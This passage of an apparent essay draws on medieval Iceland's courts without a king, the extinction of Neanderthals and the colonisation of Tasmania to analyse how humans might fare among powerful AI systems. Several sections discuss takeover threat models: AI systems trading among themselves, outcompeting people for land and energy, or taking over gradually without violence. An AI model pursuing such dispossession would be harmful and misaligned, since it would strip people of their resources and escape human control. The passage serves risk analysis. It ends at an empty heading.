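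AI systems might be equals in Hobbes's sense, if a few of them acting together could disable any other. People living among much stronger AI systems would be closer to Hume's creatures. Iceland's history is mainly relevant to relations among the AI systems, and to whether near-equals need a ruler, as Hobbes argued.

### Courts without an executive

Settlers, many of them from Norway, began to farm Iceland around 870, and from about 930 they held a general assembly every summer. The assembly made laws and ran courts, but the country had no king, army or police. The assembly's one official, the law-speaker, recited a third of the law from memory each year.

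According to the Icelandic law books, there were 39 chieftaincies, and only the chiefs who held them could sit in the law-making body and name the judges. A chieftaincy was private property that its owner could sell, give away or leave to an heir, but it was worth little without followers. Every farmer had to declare himself a follower of some chief, but he could switch to another. Sverrir Jakobsson (2016), in *From Charismatic Power to State Power*, concludes that chiefs had to be energetic and charismatic to keep their men.

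The economist David Friedman made this system famous in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979). He asked how a court could be useful when nobody had the job of enforcing its verdicts, and his answer depended on who owned the claim against a wrongdoer. In Iceland, even a killing was handled through a private suit. The victim or his family had a right to compensation and could transfer that right to someone else.

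### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a rich farmer called Grímr kills the brother of a poor one called Ketill. Grímr owes compensation if he admits the killing, but if he hides it, he commits murder, a much graver offence that he may not be able to settle with money.

Ketill has the right to sue but no armed friends, so he gives his claim to a powerful neighbour or sells it for part of the expected payment. The neighbour takes it because he hopes to gain money and a reputation for winning. He summons Grímr to the assembly, brings witnesses and argues the case before judges the chiefs have named.

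If the court finds against Grímr, he can pay. If he refuses, he becomes an outlaw. Anyone may then kill him without owing compensation, and anyone who shelters him also breaks the law. He can still gather his friends and fight, but every man they wound or kill gives another family a claim, and each unpaid claim brings more people into the coalition against him. His friends also know that the law is against them. So Grímr is usually better off paying, and if he sees this in advance, he has a reason not to attack even a poor man.

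Friedman illustrates the strength of these incentives with a scene from *Njal's Saga*, in which a fight is about to break out at the assembly. One faction asks a friendly neutral what he will do. He promises to help them if they are losing and, if they are winning, to stop the fight before they kill more men than they can afford to pay for.

Friedman's account makes settling disputes look more like a market than it usually was. In *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland*, Jón Viðar Sigurðsson describes chiefs taking over their followers' cases out of an obligation of friendship, with little regard to who was in the right. A chief who refused would worry his other followers, who could leave him. The chiefs on each side then usually agreed to let a third party decide. Arbitrators had a reason to be moderate, because the roles might be reversed in the next dispute.

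In one case from around 1180, Páll Sölvason's wife tried to gouge out the eye of the chief Hvamm-Sturla and wounded him in the face. Mediators got Páll to let Sturla set his own compensation, and Sturla demanded the value of 240 cows. Páll turned to Jón Loptsson, the most powerful chief in the country, who made Sturla reduce the demand. Jón then offered to foster Sturla's son, and the final compensation was worth 30 cows.

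Sturla's earlier quarrel with the chief Einarr Þorgilsson was harder to settle. Courts sentenced both men to three years' exile, and each responded by seizing the other's property. Einarr looted and burned Sturla's farm, and a bishop's ruling did not satisfy Sturla. After about fourteen years and a battle that Einarr lost, the two most powerful chiefs of the day gave a judgement that both sides accepted.

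In both cases, the settlement depended on someone who was stronger than the parties but did not want to rule them. Iceland's peace therefore relied on some chiefs being stronger than others, but on none being strong enough to do without the rest.

### How much violence there was

Friedman estimated that during the worst period, the civil war of the thirteenth century, battle and execution killed about one person in ten thousand each year, roughly the American murder rate when he wrote. In a population of some 60,000 to 70,000, that means six or seven deaths a year. The rate is less than half of Eisner's estimate for fifteenth-century England, which had a king, sheriffs and royal judges. But Friedman's figure depends on deaths recorded by medieval writers, who took little interest in farmhands.

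Science News' *Big Viking families nurtured murder* gives a very different number. It reports that around 18% of the men named in the family sagas one research team studied were murdered. This figure is probably far too high for the whole population, because men got into sagas largely by feuding.

The same research suggests that the law protected the weak only partly. *Family counts* (Palmstierna, Frangou and colleagues) found that killers had on average twice as many relatives as their victims. If transferable claims had worked as well as Friedman thought, the size of a victim's family should have mattered much less. The gap in family size was small for men who killed only once, so a few repeat killers with big families probably explain much of it. Dunbar and Wallette (2024) add in *Are there fitness benefits to violence?* that killers left more grandchildren than other men, although they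 often suffered heavily for it.

In *Conflict and cooperation among the Vikings*, Dunbar, Clark and Hurst found that families were more willing to accept money for a killing when they stood to lose more by taking revenge. This fits the bargaining model, in which the side that would lose more by fighting settles for less. The sagas are literature, and those about the early period were written centuries after the events, so all these counts partly reflect how later Icelanders imagined that society.

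### People outside the bargain

Only farmers with enough property had the right to choose a chief. Włodzimierz Gogłoza (2018), in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, criticises Friedman's libertarian followers for treating these farmers as if they were the whole population. Around 1100, Iceland had 4,560 farmers with full rights, out of roughly 60,000 people. The comparison is a little unfair, since the total includes the farmers' wives and children. But most Icelanders were labourers and other dependants, and a labourer automatically counted as a follower of his master's chief.

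Some people had much less protection. Early Iceland had slaves, and debtors could still fall into bondage after full slavery had died out. An able-bodied person who belonged to no household could be driven out, castrated or even killed, and the attackers owed nothing. Tenant farmers had legal rights, though historians disagree about how freely they could use them. The archaeologist Orri Vésteinsson thinks that by the twelfth century many were "not politically free in anything but the most technical sense", while Sigurðsson thinks they were fairly independent.

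Friedman's mechanism protects a weak person only if the law gives that person a claim to transfer. Ketill was poor but could sue, while vagrants had no claim that a powerful neighbour could take to court. In a society of AI systems, people might be in Ketill's position if they had enforceable claims and several strong systems competed to collect on them. Without such claims, peace among the strong systems would do as little for people as peace among the chiefs did for vagrants.

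### How the balance broke down

The law did not stop one man from holding several chieftaincies. Families collected them by purchase, gift, marriage and inheritance, and by the early thirteenth century a few families held most of them. In 1190, Guðmundr Þorvaldsson gained control of two in the north and used them to abolish the spring assembly in his district, claiming to be preventing conflict there.

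Farmers' main protection was their right to change chiefs, but a farmer needed special permission to follow a chief from outside his own quarter of the country. Once one family held all the chieftaincies within reach, this right gave him very little protection. Some lords began to collect tolls in sheep and cheese.

The regional lords then turned on each other. Nearly all of them were related by blood or marriage, which complicated the fighting. The Sturlung family, whose rise began with Hvamm-Sturla's sons, split into hostile camps at the height of its power. From about 1235 the wars became vicious. In 1238 an alliance of rivals destroyed a Sturlung army. In 1241 agents of Gizurr Þorvaldsson, one of the victors, killed the historian and chief Snorri Sturluson. In 1253 enemies burned down Gizurr's farm, killing his wife and three sons.

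Several of these men had become retainers of the Norwegian king, hoping to use him against their rivals. In the late 1240s the two strongest asked him to decide between them, and after that nobody could rule in Iceland without his support. By the late 1250s three men held every chieftaincy, and all three were beholden to him. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders agreed to become his taxpaying subjects, and he guaranteed them shipping and trade with Norway.

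New law codes soon made the king responsible for prosecuting crimes and outlawed nearly all private feuding. Another study by Sigurðsson, *Changing Layers of Jurisdiction and the Reshaping of Icelandic Society c. 1220-1350* (2007), describes how leading Icelanders came to draw their power from the king instead of the farmers. But the Icelanders kept their land and a separate body of law, and members of the old ruling families continued to hold office. This was mild by the standards of conquest, partly because the king needed local men to govern for him.

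### Why power concentrated

Historians disagree about when the concentration started. Haki Antonsson contrasts two views in his survey of medieval Iceland, published in *History*. Sigurðsson estimates that there were fifty to sixty chieftaincies until the mid-eleventh century and that their number then fell steadily until about 1220. On this view, the concentration was already well under way and only sped up in the thirteenth century. Gunnar Karlsson thought that the system of 36 to 39 chieftaincies really existed for most of the period, which makes the change later and more sudden. The oldest surviving Icelandic text dates from the 1120s or early 1130s, so neither side has much contemporary evidence for the first two centuries.

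One explanation is the tithe, a yearly 1% property tax that Iceland adopted in 1096 or 1097. Half of it went to the owners of local churches, many of whom were chiefs, and some church farms paid no tithe themselves. This gave ambitious men an income that didn't depend on keeping followers happy. An article in the libertarian periodical Formulations (1994) attributes the compulsory tithe to Iceland's adoption of a single religion around 1000. Antonsson doubts that the tithe was the main cause, since churches were also expensive to maintain, but he thinks it probably helped the leading men in each region extend their authority.

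Jakobsson gives more weight to a letter of 1190 in which the Norwegian archbishop forbade priests to hold chieftaincies. In 1143 almost half the chiefs had been priests. After the ban, some powerful families chose the Church over chieftaincies, which made it easier for others, including the Sturlungs, to gain power. The new lords could also present their rule as the Christian duty of keeping order, which made seeking power look respectable.

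Neither explanation accounts for why the winners went to war instead of enjoying what they had. Jakobsson suggests that their regional lordships lacked tradition and legal recognition. A lord often ruled on behalf of other men who still owned their chieftaincies, so his position was never secure. The commitment problem may also have contributed, since a lord who let a rival gain another district would face a stronger enemy the next year.

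The Norwegian king's interference is a less convincing explanation for the first stage, because a few families had taken over most of the country before Icelandic chiefs drew him into their quarrels around 1220. He made the later wars worse by backing one man and then another.

These causes could all have worked together, and a single case can't separate them. Iceland does show that competing enforcers can share one legal system for centuries without a ruler, if they are nearly equal and people can move between them. It also shows that such a balance doesn't maintain itself. Each purchase or marriage might be lawful and harmless on its own, and by the time the danger was obvious, the farmers had few independent chiefs left to turn to. The same could happen among AI systems if control of them passed into a few hands, as may already be happening among AI developers.

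## Neanderthals and the other extinct human species

AI systems and people would have much less in common than Iceland's chiefs and farmers, who belonged to one people and lived under one law. The closest precedent came when modern humans, *Homo sapiens*, spread out of Africa and met other human species, none of which survive. Some writers on AI risk, including Hendrycks and colleagues, cite the Neanderthals as a warning. How far the warning applies depends on how the Neanderthals disappeared, which researchers still dispute.

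### Which species disappeared, and when

Around 60,000 years ago, at least four human species were alive, and perhaps five. *Homo sapiens* was about to spread from Africa across the other continents. Neanderthals lived from Iberia to Siberia. The Denisovans, known mainly from DNA and a few bones and teeth, lived in Asia. *Homo floresiensis*, which was about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. Its known bones are at least 60,000 years old, but stone tools that it probably made date to as late as about 50,000 years ago. The known remains of *Homo luzonensis*, from the Philippines, are at least 50,000 years old and could be much older, so the species may have died out long before modern humans arrived.

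When the Denisovans died out is almost as uncertain. In 2024, Huan Xia and colleagues identified a Denisovan rib from a cave on the Tibetan Plateau, in a layer between 48,000 and 32,000 years old. The economist Angus Chu (2022) writes in *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy* that the Denisovans may have survived until as late as 20,000 years ago.

Neanderthals are much better dated. Tom Higham and colleagues (2014), in *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance*, used nearly 200 radiocarbon dates from 40 sites between Russia and Spain to conclude with 95% probability that Neanderthals disappeared between about 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years. More recent finds have lengthened the estimated overlap. *Homo sapiens reached the higher latitudes of Europe by 45,000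 years ago* (2024) describes modern human bones from a cave at Ranis in Germany. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, put the start of the overlap in that region at around 47,000 years ago.

Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe for about 7,000 years, but for much less time in any one valley. Dates for bone tools from Belgian caves suggest that the two species never lived there at the same time.

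Radiocarbon dating is also near its limit at this age. A 40,000-year-old bone has less than 1% of its original carbon-14 left, and if 1% of the carbon in a sample from it is modern, the bone will seem to be only about 33,000 years old. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a bone from Goyet in Belgium with a radiocarbon date of 37,000 to 36,000 years, which varnish had probably contaminated. Its mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother, was identical to that of another Goyet individual who lived 43,000 to 42,000 years ago. *Buca della Iena and Grotta del Capriolo*, a 2025 study of two Italian caves, mentions that Neanderthals may have survived later elsewhere but keeps 40,000 years ago as the date of their disappearance from Europe as a whole.

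*Mapping Interactions of Homo neanderthalensis and Homo sapiens* describes fossils from Apidima Cave in Greece which suggest that modern humans reached Europe more than 200,000 years ago. Neanderthals lived on in Europe for some 160,000 years more. So being *Homo sapiens* was not enough to displace them, and something else must have changed by the time the two species met later.

### What the genomes show

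Neanderthals and modern humans had children together. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, a 2024 study of some of the first modern humans in Europe, dates the interbreeding that gave all living non-Africans Neanderthal ancestry to between 49,000 and 45,000 years ago. It puts the Neanderthal share of their ancestry at 2–3%. The same year, Leonardo Iasi and colleagues compared more than 300 ancient and modern genomes and got a slightly wider range, from 50,500 to 43,500 years ago. Africans have up to about 0.3% Neanderthal ancestry. People in New Guinea and Aboriginal Australians also have Denisovan ancestry, roughly 2–5% depending on the method.

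Some mixing also happened later. A man from Oase in Romania about 40,000 years ago and four people from Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria about 44,000 years ago probably had Neanderthal ancestors within the previous 10 to 20 generations. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent modern human ancestry in the late Neanderthals they studied. Perhaps the children of mixed couples mostly grew up among modern humans, or perhaps nobody has yet sampled a Neanderthal with such ancestry.

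Genomes also suggest that Neanderthals in western Europe lived in larger or better-connected groups than those in Siberia. The eleven individuals that an earlier study sampled at Chagyrskaya Cave in Siberia included several close relatives and had very little genetic diversity, which gave the impression of a species dying out in tiny, inbred bands. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues took DNA from 27 Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France, and obtained a high-quality genome from one who lived at Goyet about 45,000 years ago. This individual's two sets of chromosomes differed at only about 1.5 positions in every 10,000, far fewer than in people today, but there was no sign of recent mating between close relatives. Harmful mutations were not building up over time either.

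Fotiadou and colleagues studied Neanderthal DNA that passes only from mother to child, using ten new sequences and 49 older ones. Nearly all late Neanderthals, from Spain to the Caucasus, descended in the maternal line from a population that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, probably in southwestern France. Earlier lineages had mostly disappeared by then, so the Neanderthal population had shrunk and recovered once long before modern humans settled in Europe. According to the study, it fell sharply again after about 45,000 years ago and was lowest about 42,000 years ago. This timing matches the arrival of modern humans well, but maternal DNA traces a single line of descent and gives only a rough idea of population size.

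The total number of Neanderthals is even less certain. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025), which simulates the meeting of Neanderthals and modern humans in Spain and Portugal, collects estimates for all of Europe that range from 5,000 to 150,000. A run of bad winters could have wiped out a population of 5,000, but the extinction of 150,000 would have required a much more persistent cause.

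### Small numbers, bad luck and absorption

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) sorts explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance into demography, environment, competition and interbreeding, and notes that these are not mutually exclusive. In some of these explanations, modern humans had no advantage.

In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019), Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 individuals over 10,000 years, with no competitors. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest populations. They then added Allee effects, the difficulties small populations have in finding mates and raising young. If no more than a quarter of the women gave birth in a given year, populations of up to 1,000 could die out. When they also added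 random swings in births and deaths, populations of every size they tried could die out. The Belgian and French genomes are evidence against the inbreeding part of this explanation, but not against the rest.

In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift* (2017), Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman assume that Neanderthals and modern humans did not differ in ability. In the model, bands of both species die out at random and other bands fill the empty places, while small numbers of modern humans keep arriving from Africa. Either species may gain ground for a while. But modern humans can lose all their European bands and start again, whereas the Neanderthals have no reserve elsewhere, so modern humans eventually replace them.

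Neanderthals could also have disappeared through interbreeding. In the 2025 model of genetic dilution, repeated small migrations of modern humans gradually replace Neanderthal DNA. ASU News' *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change* reports a simulation of 1,500 generations in which more numerous modern humans slowly absorb the Neanderthals as both species range further each year. This could happen without anyone dying early. But the present 2–3% share of Neanderthal DNA limits how much absorption can explain. If everyone in both populations had left equal numbers of descendants, that share would require between 32 and 49 modern humans for each Neanderthal. Natural selection later removed some Neanderthal DNA, which would make the ratio less extreme, but many Neanderthals probably still left no living descendants.

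The climate was certainly hard on Neanderthals, but they had survived earlier cold periods. According to the textbook chapter *Archaic Homo*, Europe had 15 major and 50 minor glacial events between about 780,000 and 125,000 years ago, and Neanderthals were there for the later ones. A climate explanation has to account for why they recovered from the earlier shocks but not from the last. One plausible answer is that this time modern humans had moved into the places from which Neanderthals would have spread again. Roberts and Bricher (2018), in *Modeling the Disappearance of the Neanderthals Using Concepts of Population Dynamics*, built equations that track both species and their prey to examine climate and competition together.

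### Competition and violence

If modern humans did have an advantage, most archaeologists think it was cultural, though a sizeable minority disagrees. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (2016), started from the standard equations that ecologists use for two competing species. In simplified form, the growth of the Neanderthal population *N* alongside *M* modern humans is

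growth of *N* = *r* × *N* × (1 − (*N* + *bM*)/*K*)

where *r* is how fast Neanderthals multiply when food is plentiful, *K* is the number that the land can feed, and *b* is how much food one modern human takes from them compared with one more Neanderthal. Modern humans have a matching equation. Gilpin and colleagues added a level of culture for each species, which interacts with its population size. A bigger group can keep up more skills, and more skills let it feed more people.

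They found that a small party of modern humans could displace a much larger resident population if it arrived with a large enough lead in culture, even if the two species were equally good at learning. Displacement is more likely if populations grow faster than culture changes, or if the gap in culture also affects how much food each side takes from the other. A party with only a slight lead may fail, because its small numbers at first limit how many skills it can maintain. This would fit the long delay between modern humans first reaching Greece and displacing the Neanderthals, though there could be other reasons.

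None of these models requires fighting, and there is very little physical evidence that the species fought each other. The best-known possible case is a Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq, who had a cut on one rib that had been healing for some weeks when he died. Steven Churchill and colleagues tested weapons on pig carcasses and concluded in 2009 that a light thrown spear was a likely cause. They thought modern humans had such weapons and Neanderthals probably did not, but an accident could also explain the wound. A Neanderthal skull from Saint-Césaire in France has a healed cut from a sharp blade, but the attacker could have been another Neanderthal.

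Somebody butchered and apparently ate several Neanderthals at Goyet. The individuals whose sex Bossoms Mesa and colleagues could determine were women, adolescent girls and young boys. None were close relatives, and chemical traces in the bones suggest they came from elsewhere. This looks very much like violence against outsiders, but nobody knows whether other Neanderthals or modern humans were responsible.

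There is no known battlefield or mass grave where modern humans killed Neanderthals. Small raids would rarely leave any trace after 40,000 years, so there may still have been a lot of killing. But we have no reason to think that killing decided which species survived.

### Trade as the winners' advantage

In *How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion* (2005), the economists Richard Horan, Erwin Bulte and Jason Shogren suggested that modern humans outcompeted Neanderthals because modern humans traded with one another. That would make the Neanderthals' extinction the most awkward precedent for the argument from trade.

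The Economist's *Homo economicus?* (2005) describes a computer model that researchers built to test whether trade could have helped modern humans displace the Neanderthals. The model includes births, deaths, hunting ability and the number of skilled and unskilled hunters in each species. At first the researchers gave both species the same abilities, but only modern humans specialised and traded. Their best hunters only hunted, while their worst made clothes and tools and exchanged them for meat. All the modern humans got more meat as a result, so they had more children. Because the supply of meat was limited, this left less for the Neanderthals, whose numbers fell to zero.

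An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose modern humans live in pairs, and hunting all day brings in 6 kilos of meat for one partner and 2 for the other. Making one person's clothes and tools takes half a day. If the partners work separately, each hunts for the other half, and together they get 3 plus 1, or 4 kilos. If the better hunter hunts all day while the other makes clothes and tools for both, they get 6. Now suppose Neanderthals are better hunters, who would bring in 7 and 3 kilos in a full day, but each works alone. A Neanderthal pair gets 5 kilos, which is less than the 6 that the weaker hunters get by dividing the work.

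Suppose also that a pair of either species needs 3 kilos a day to raise enough children to replace itself, and that everyone's catch shrinks as more people hunt the same herds. Modern humans will multiply until catches fall to half their original level, when each of their pairs gets 3 kilos and each Neanderthal pair gets 2.5. Neanderthals can hold their numbers only if catches stay at or above 60% of the original level. Modern humans will keep multiplying past that point, so Neanderthals will die out, which ecologists call competitive exclusion.

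Extinction can happen very gradually. If 10,000 Neanderthals lost 1% of their number in each generation of 25 years, it would take about 17,000 years until fewer than ten were left. At 5% a generation, it would take about 3,400 years. Even at 5%, a person would see the population shrink by only about a tenth in fifty years, much less than it might in one hard winter.

In Horan and colleagues' own simulation runs, Neanderthals went extinct after 2,500 to 30,000 years. The Economist thought this range fitted reality well, since people believed in 2005 that the two species had shared Europe for about 10,000 years. Only the faster runs fit current dates. Matching so wide a range is also a weak test of the model, since the longest time is twelve times the shortest. The more interesting result is that modern humans won in some runs even though Neanderthals had the biological advantage.

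### Did only one species trade?

The model uses a difference in trade to explain the extinction, but it assumes that difference. There is good evidence that modern humans exchanged goods over long distances, such as sea-shell jewellery found far from any coast and tools made from stone that came from elsewhere. The evidence about Neanderthals is mostly a lack of any signs of trade. In a press release on Newswise, Shogren pointed out that their technology hardly changed for many thousands of years, and that nothing suggests a formal division of labour or trade between groups.

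However, trade in meat, furs or help with a hunt would leave nothing to dig up. Neanderthals also now look more capable than they did in 2005. Science News' *Neandertals may have hunted in horse-trapping teams 200,000 years ago* reports that organised parties drove wild horses into traps on a German lakeshore, which takes planning and several people with different tasks. The better-connected groups of late Neanderthals in Belgium must at least have exchanged mates. This doesn't prove that Neanderthals specialised as modern humans did, but the gap between the species was probably smaller than it is in the model.

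Even if only modern humans traded, the reason needs explaining, and Salon's *The paleoeconomic case for free trade* (2006) complained that the three economists' earlier paper never explained it satisfactorily. Their *Coevolutionary Investments in Human Speech and Trade* (2006) proposes an explanation. Trading is worthwhile only if others trade too, so a population can get stuck without it even though everyone would gain. Speech makes trade easier, and trade makes speech more useful. But the throat that lets us speak also makes us worse at breathing and chewing and more likely to choke. Modern humans could therefore have evolved to talk and trade while Neanderthals evolved to be more muscular. The paper assumes that Neanderthals had primitive speech at best. But The Economist had reported a year earlier that scholars thought Neanderthals were capable of speech and probably about as clever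 as us. If those scholars were right, this explanation is much weaker.

The economics blog Econlib objected that the 2005 paper had too much mathematics for the amount of convincing evidence in it. That seems fair about the prehistory, but the model still matters for AI because its logic doesn't depend on what Neanderthals were really like. It requires only that one group cooperates much better internally than the other, that the groups don't depend on each other, and that both live off the same limited resource. AI systems that trade very quickly with one another, and less and less with people, would meet the first two conditions. They would meet the third if they wanted the land and energy that people live on. Peace among them would then make things worse for people, because AI systems that wasted no resources on fighting each other could expand faster.

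### Why competition need not end in extinction

Losing ground to a competitor is not the same as disappearing, and Chu's model shows what can make the difference. Two groups of hunter-gatherers divide a fixed amount of land, and the larger group gets more of it. The rule is

ratio of land = (ratio of population)^φ

where φ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, each group gets half of the land whatever its size. At 1, a group with twice as many people gets twice as much land. Chu calls φ decisiveness, and it plays much the same part as decisiveness in Hirshleifer's model of anarchy.

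Suppose one group has a combined advantage of 5% in hunting, hours of work and the cost of raising children, and that labour and land count equally in producing food. If φ is 0.5, the two populations coexist permanently at a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. If φ is 0.9, the ratio is about 2.7 to 1. If φ is 1, the weaker group dies out, however small the other's advantage. So the weaker group's survival depends less on the size of the gap than on whether something, such as a mountain refuge or a law, lets it keep some land even when it is badly outnumbered.

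The winners in this model needn't be better off, either. Neanderthals had bigger bodies and may have been better hunters, so Chu infers that modern humans won by having more children, on less food per person. Neanderthals would have eaten better than their rivals until they died out. AI systems would have an enormous advantage in multiplying because copying them takes so few resources.

### Sometimes or by default

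In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* in July 2024, Erich Grunewald replied to Barnett's argument that AI systems would do worse by going to war than by trading, and would be unlikely to unite against people. Grunewald argued that the same was true of modern humans and Neanderthals. Violence was harmful and could escalate, peaceful exchange might have avoided those risks, and modern humans had no single leader and often fought one another. Neanderthals still went extinct, largely, he thought, because of what modern humans did. He added that AI systems might also outnumber people and multiply faster, and that a takeover need not be a single violent event.

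Barnett agreed that when two populations live side by side, the less intelligent one sometimes dies out through competition and violence. But he denied that a more intelligent population generally develops instrumental goals that lead to the other's extinction when the two don't share values. He also thought the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent was rather weak.

His denial includes claims about how often such extinctions happen and why. The record of human species seems to count against him on frequency, since only one of the four or five is left, but these cases aren't independent because the same species survived each time. Nobody knows what ended the Denisovans or the people of Flores, and *Homo luzonensis* may have died out before *Homo sapiens* arrived. Neanderthals are therefore the only case with much evidence about causes, and one case can't establish a default.

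Barnett's claim about motives is better supported. There is no evidence that modern humans set out to make Neanderthals extinct, either as an end or as a means to one. But this makes the Neanderthal case more worrying for people, because Barnett's reasons for expecting peace are reasons for an AI not to start a war. They don't apply to a competitor that uses up what the other side lives on without ever considering war. Owen Cotton-Barratt made a related point in the same discussion, that arguments for expecting a peaceful takeover rather than a violent one are little comfort to anyone who fears both.

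Barnett suggested that our best hope in the long run may be to merge with AIs, perhaps as Neanderthals merged with us. No group of Neanderthals kept its land or way of life, though more than six billion people now carry some Neanderthal DNA. A similar merger would be a poor outcome for most people alive when it began.

### Ants and pigs

Another popular comparison is that AI systems would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputed it in *We don't trade with ants* (2023). She argued that ants could do many useful things for us in exchange for sugar, such as cleaning the inside of pipes or leaving our kitchens when asked, but that we can't trade with them because we can't tell them what we want. AI systems already talk to us, so the main obstacle to trading with ants would be missing.

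Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, has answered this with the example of pigs. They are a harder case for Grace because people can communicate with them to some extent, which makes trade possible without making it better than taking. A pig learns signals, and its owner has a fair idea of what it wants. Some pigs have even hunted for truffles in return for food. Yet people mostly keep pigs to eat them. They want the pig's body, which it cannot sell and go on living, and the pig has no power to refuse.

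Pigs also show that a species can survive while most of its members live badly. Hundreds of millions of pigs exist because people find them useful, and most live short lives in confinement. AI systems that needed human bodies or work might keep our species alive in conditions that nobody would accept.

Neanderthals don't fit the comparison with ants or with pigs well. Unlike ants, they were close enough to modern humans to have children with them, and they could surely have made themselves understood at least by gesture. If the two species seldom traded, it probably wasn't because they couldn't communicate at all. And nothing suggests that modern humans kept Neanderthals for food or labour, as we keep pigs. Modern humans wanted the game and shelter that Neanderthals used, and they could get these without dealing with Neanderthals. People who lived on land that AI systems could put to other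 uses would be in a similar position, whether or not the AI systems enjoyed talking to them.

### No owner, no law and no decision

In the trade model, the herds belong to nobody. If Neanderthals had owned their hunting grounds, and someone had enforced their property rights, modern humans would have had to pay for every animal they took there. Modern humans' greater efficiency as hunters would have made the grounds more valuable to the owners. Even as worse hunters, Neanderthals could have lived partly on the rent, as Hanson and Assadi hope people will live among AI systems.

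Nobody could enforce such a title. Assadi observed on AXRP that hunter-gatherers mostly don't have property in our sense. They expect a good hunter to share his kills, and they ridicule, shun or even murder one who persistently refuses. Such rules can work well inside a band, where everyone knows everyone else, but they gave a Neanderthal no claim on modern humans in the next valley. There is also no sign of a court, assembly or treaty that included both species, though an agreement between two bands would have left no trace.

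In a discussion with Filan, Assadi imagined a future in which AI systems work alongside people for some decades, better than us at some things and worse at others, and so join the existing property system before they can do without us. As far as anyone can tell, Neanderthals and modern humans had no such period, and that difference could be decisive. Similarly, chimpanzees keep track of relatives, favours and rivals, but people never joined that system, so it has never protected chimpanzees from us.

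It is also hard to see how anyone could have decided to destroy the Neanderthals, because the modern humans who entered Europe lived in scattered bands over several thousand years, and most of them could not have known of one another. The Neanderthals' extinction is therefore weak evidence that stronger groups choose to exterminate weaker ones. But if any of the competition models is right, a sincere promise of peace from every modern human in Europe would not have saved the Neanderthals. They would have needed hunting grounds that others could not use without their consent.

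## Tasmania and the Chatham Islands: near-total destruction after contact

The British founded a colony in Tasmania in 1803 and, unlike the modern humans who occupied the Neanderthals' hunting grounds, left many written records of how they took over the island. In 1835 two Māori groups took over the Chatham Islands, about 900 kilometres east of New Zealand. In both places, more than nine-tenths of the original population was probably gone within a few decades.

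### Tasmania before the war

People had lived in Tasmania for at least 40,000 years, the last 12,000 of them cut off from mainland Australia by rising seas. The Tasmanians, or palawa, lived in bands of perhaps 30 to 80 people, which historians group into about nine nations. *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Byard and Maxwell-Stewart, 2024) collects estimates of their original population that range from 800 to 20,000. The estimates fell after the British removed the survivors. In 1815 two colonists put the population at about 7,000, but in 1843 the Quaker James Backhouse claimed it had never exceeded 1,000.

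Byard and Maxwell-Stewart estimate Tasmania's original population by working backwards from January 1831, when at least 311 Tasmanians were still alive. In their most cautious model, sexually transmitted disease, a respiratory illness that spread from 1827 and the loss of land together left about 8% of the original population, which implies a total of about 3,850. If severe "crusted" scabies was also killing people, the survivors were a smaller share of a larger population. The estimate is then about 6,800 if 2.5% of Tasmanians had crusted scabies, and about 10,000 if 5% did. The method is unreliable because dividing by such a small surviving share turns a small error in the assumptions into a large one in the estimate. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart think the true figure was probably above 5,000 and certainly above 2,000.

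### Sheep, hunger and guerrilla war

For generations the Tasmanians had burned the country regularly, which kept the grassland open for the animals they hunted. The open land also attracted settlers, who could graze sheep or plough without first clearing trees. The British Crown took the grasslands, granted them to free settlers with capital, and supplied convicts as cheap labour. In the early 1820s the settlers switched from producing mutton for local people to producing fine wool for London, and the number of sheep rose sharply. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart estimate that the Tasmanians had lost about 35% of their resources by 1825 and 80% by 1830.

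As the Tasmanians lost their land, they changed their targets. Before 1815 they mostly attacked kangaroo hunters and their dogs. Later they attacked sheep, and after 1827 they increasingly raided huts for flour, presumably because they were hungry. The governor declared martial law in November 1828 and sent out armed parties to track the bands down. In late 1830 more than 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts swept through the settled districts in a line, but caught very few people.

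So That We Remember's *December 14*, a web page on the killings, reproduces figures from *The Black War* by the historian Nicholas Clements. In eastern Tasmania, 219 colonists and 260 Tasmanians were reported killed between 1824 and 1831. Clements thinks the Tasmanian toll was closer to 600, and the historian Lyndall Ryan puts it at 878. On Clements's estimate, the Tasmanians killed more than one colonist for every three people they lost, and he calls the war the most evenly matched frontier conflict in Australian history.

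Relative to population, the losses were very uneven. The war killed about 15 in every 10,000 colonists a year. If there were about 1,000 Tasmanians in the east when it began and 600 of them died violently, it killed 1,364 in every 10,000 of them a year, about ninety times the colonists' rate. The colonists could also replace their dead, while the Tasmanians were having fewer and fewer children. The colony took in at least 73,500 convicts over its first fifty years, and at that average rate, two months of arrivals made up for everyone the Tasmanians killed in eight years.

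Violence was only one cause of the collapse. Tasmania seems to have escaped smallpox, but hunger weakens resistance to infection. People hiding from armed parties also risked being found whenever they lit a fire to cook or keep warm. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart therefore argue that the colonists were responsible for more than the deaths by gunshot. In their middle model, about 800 violent deaths make up roughly 30% of the losses from war and dispossession, and disease and infertility account for many more.

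### Flinders Island

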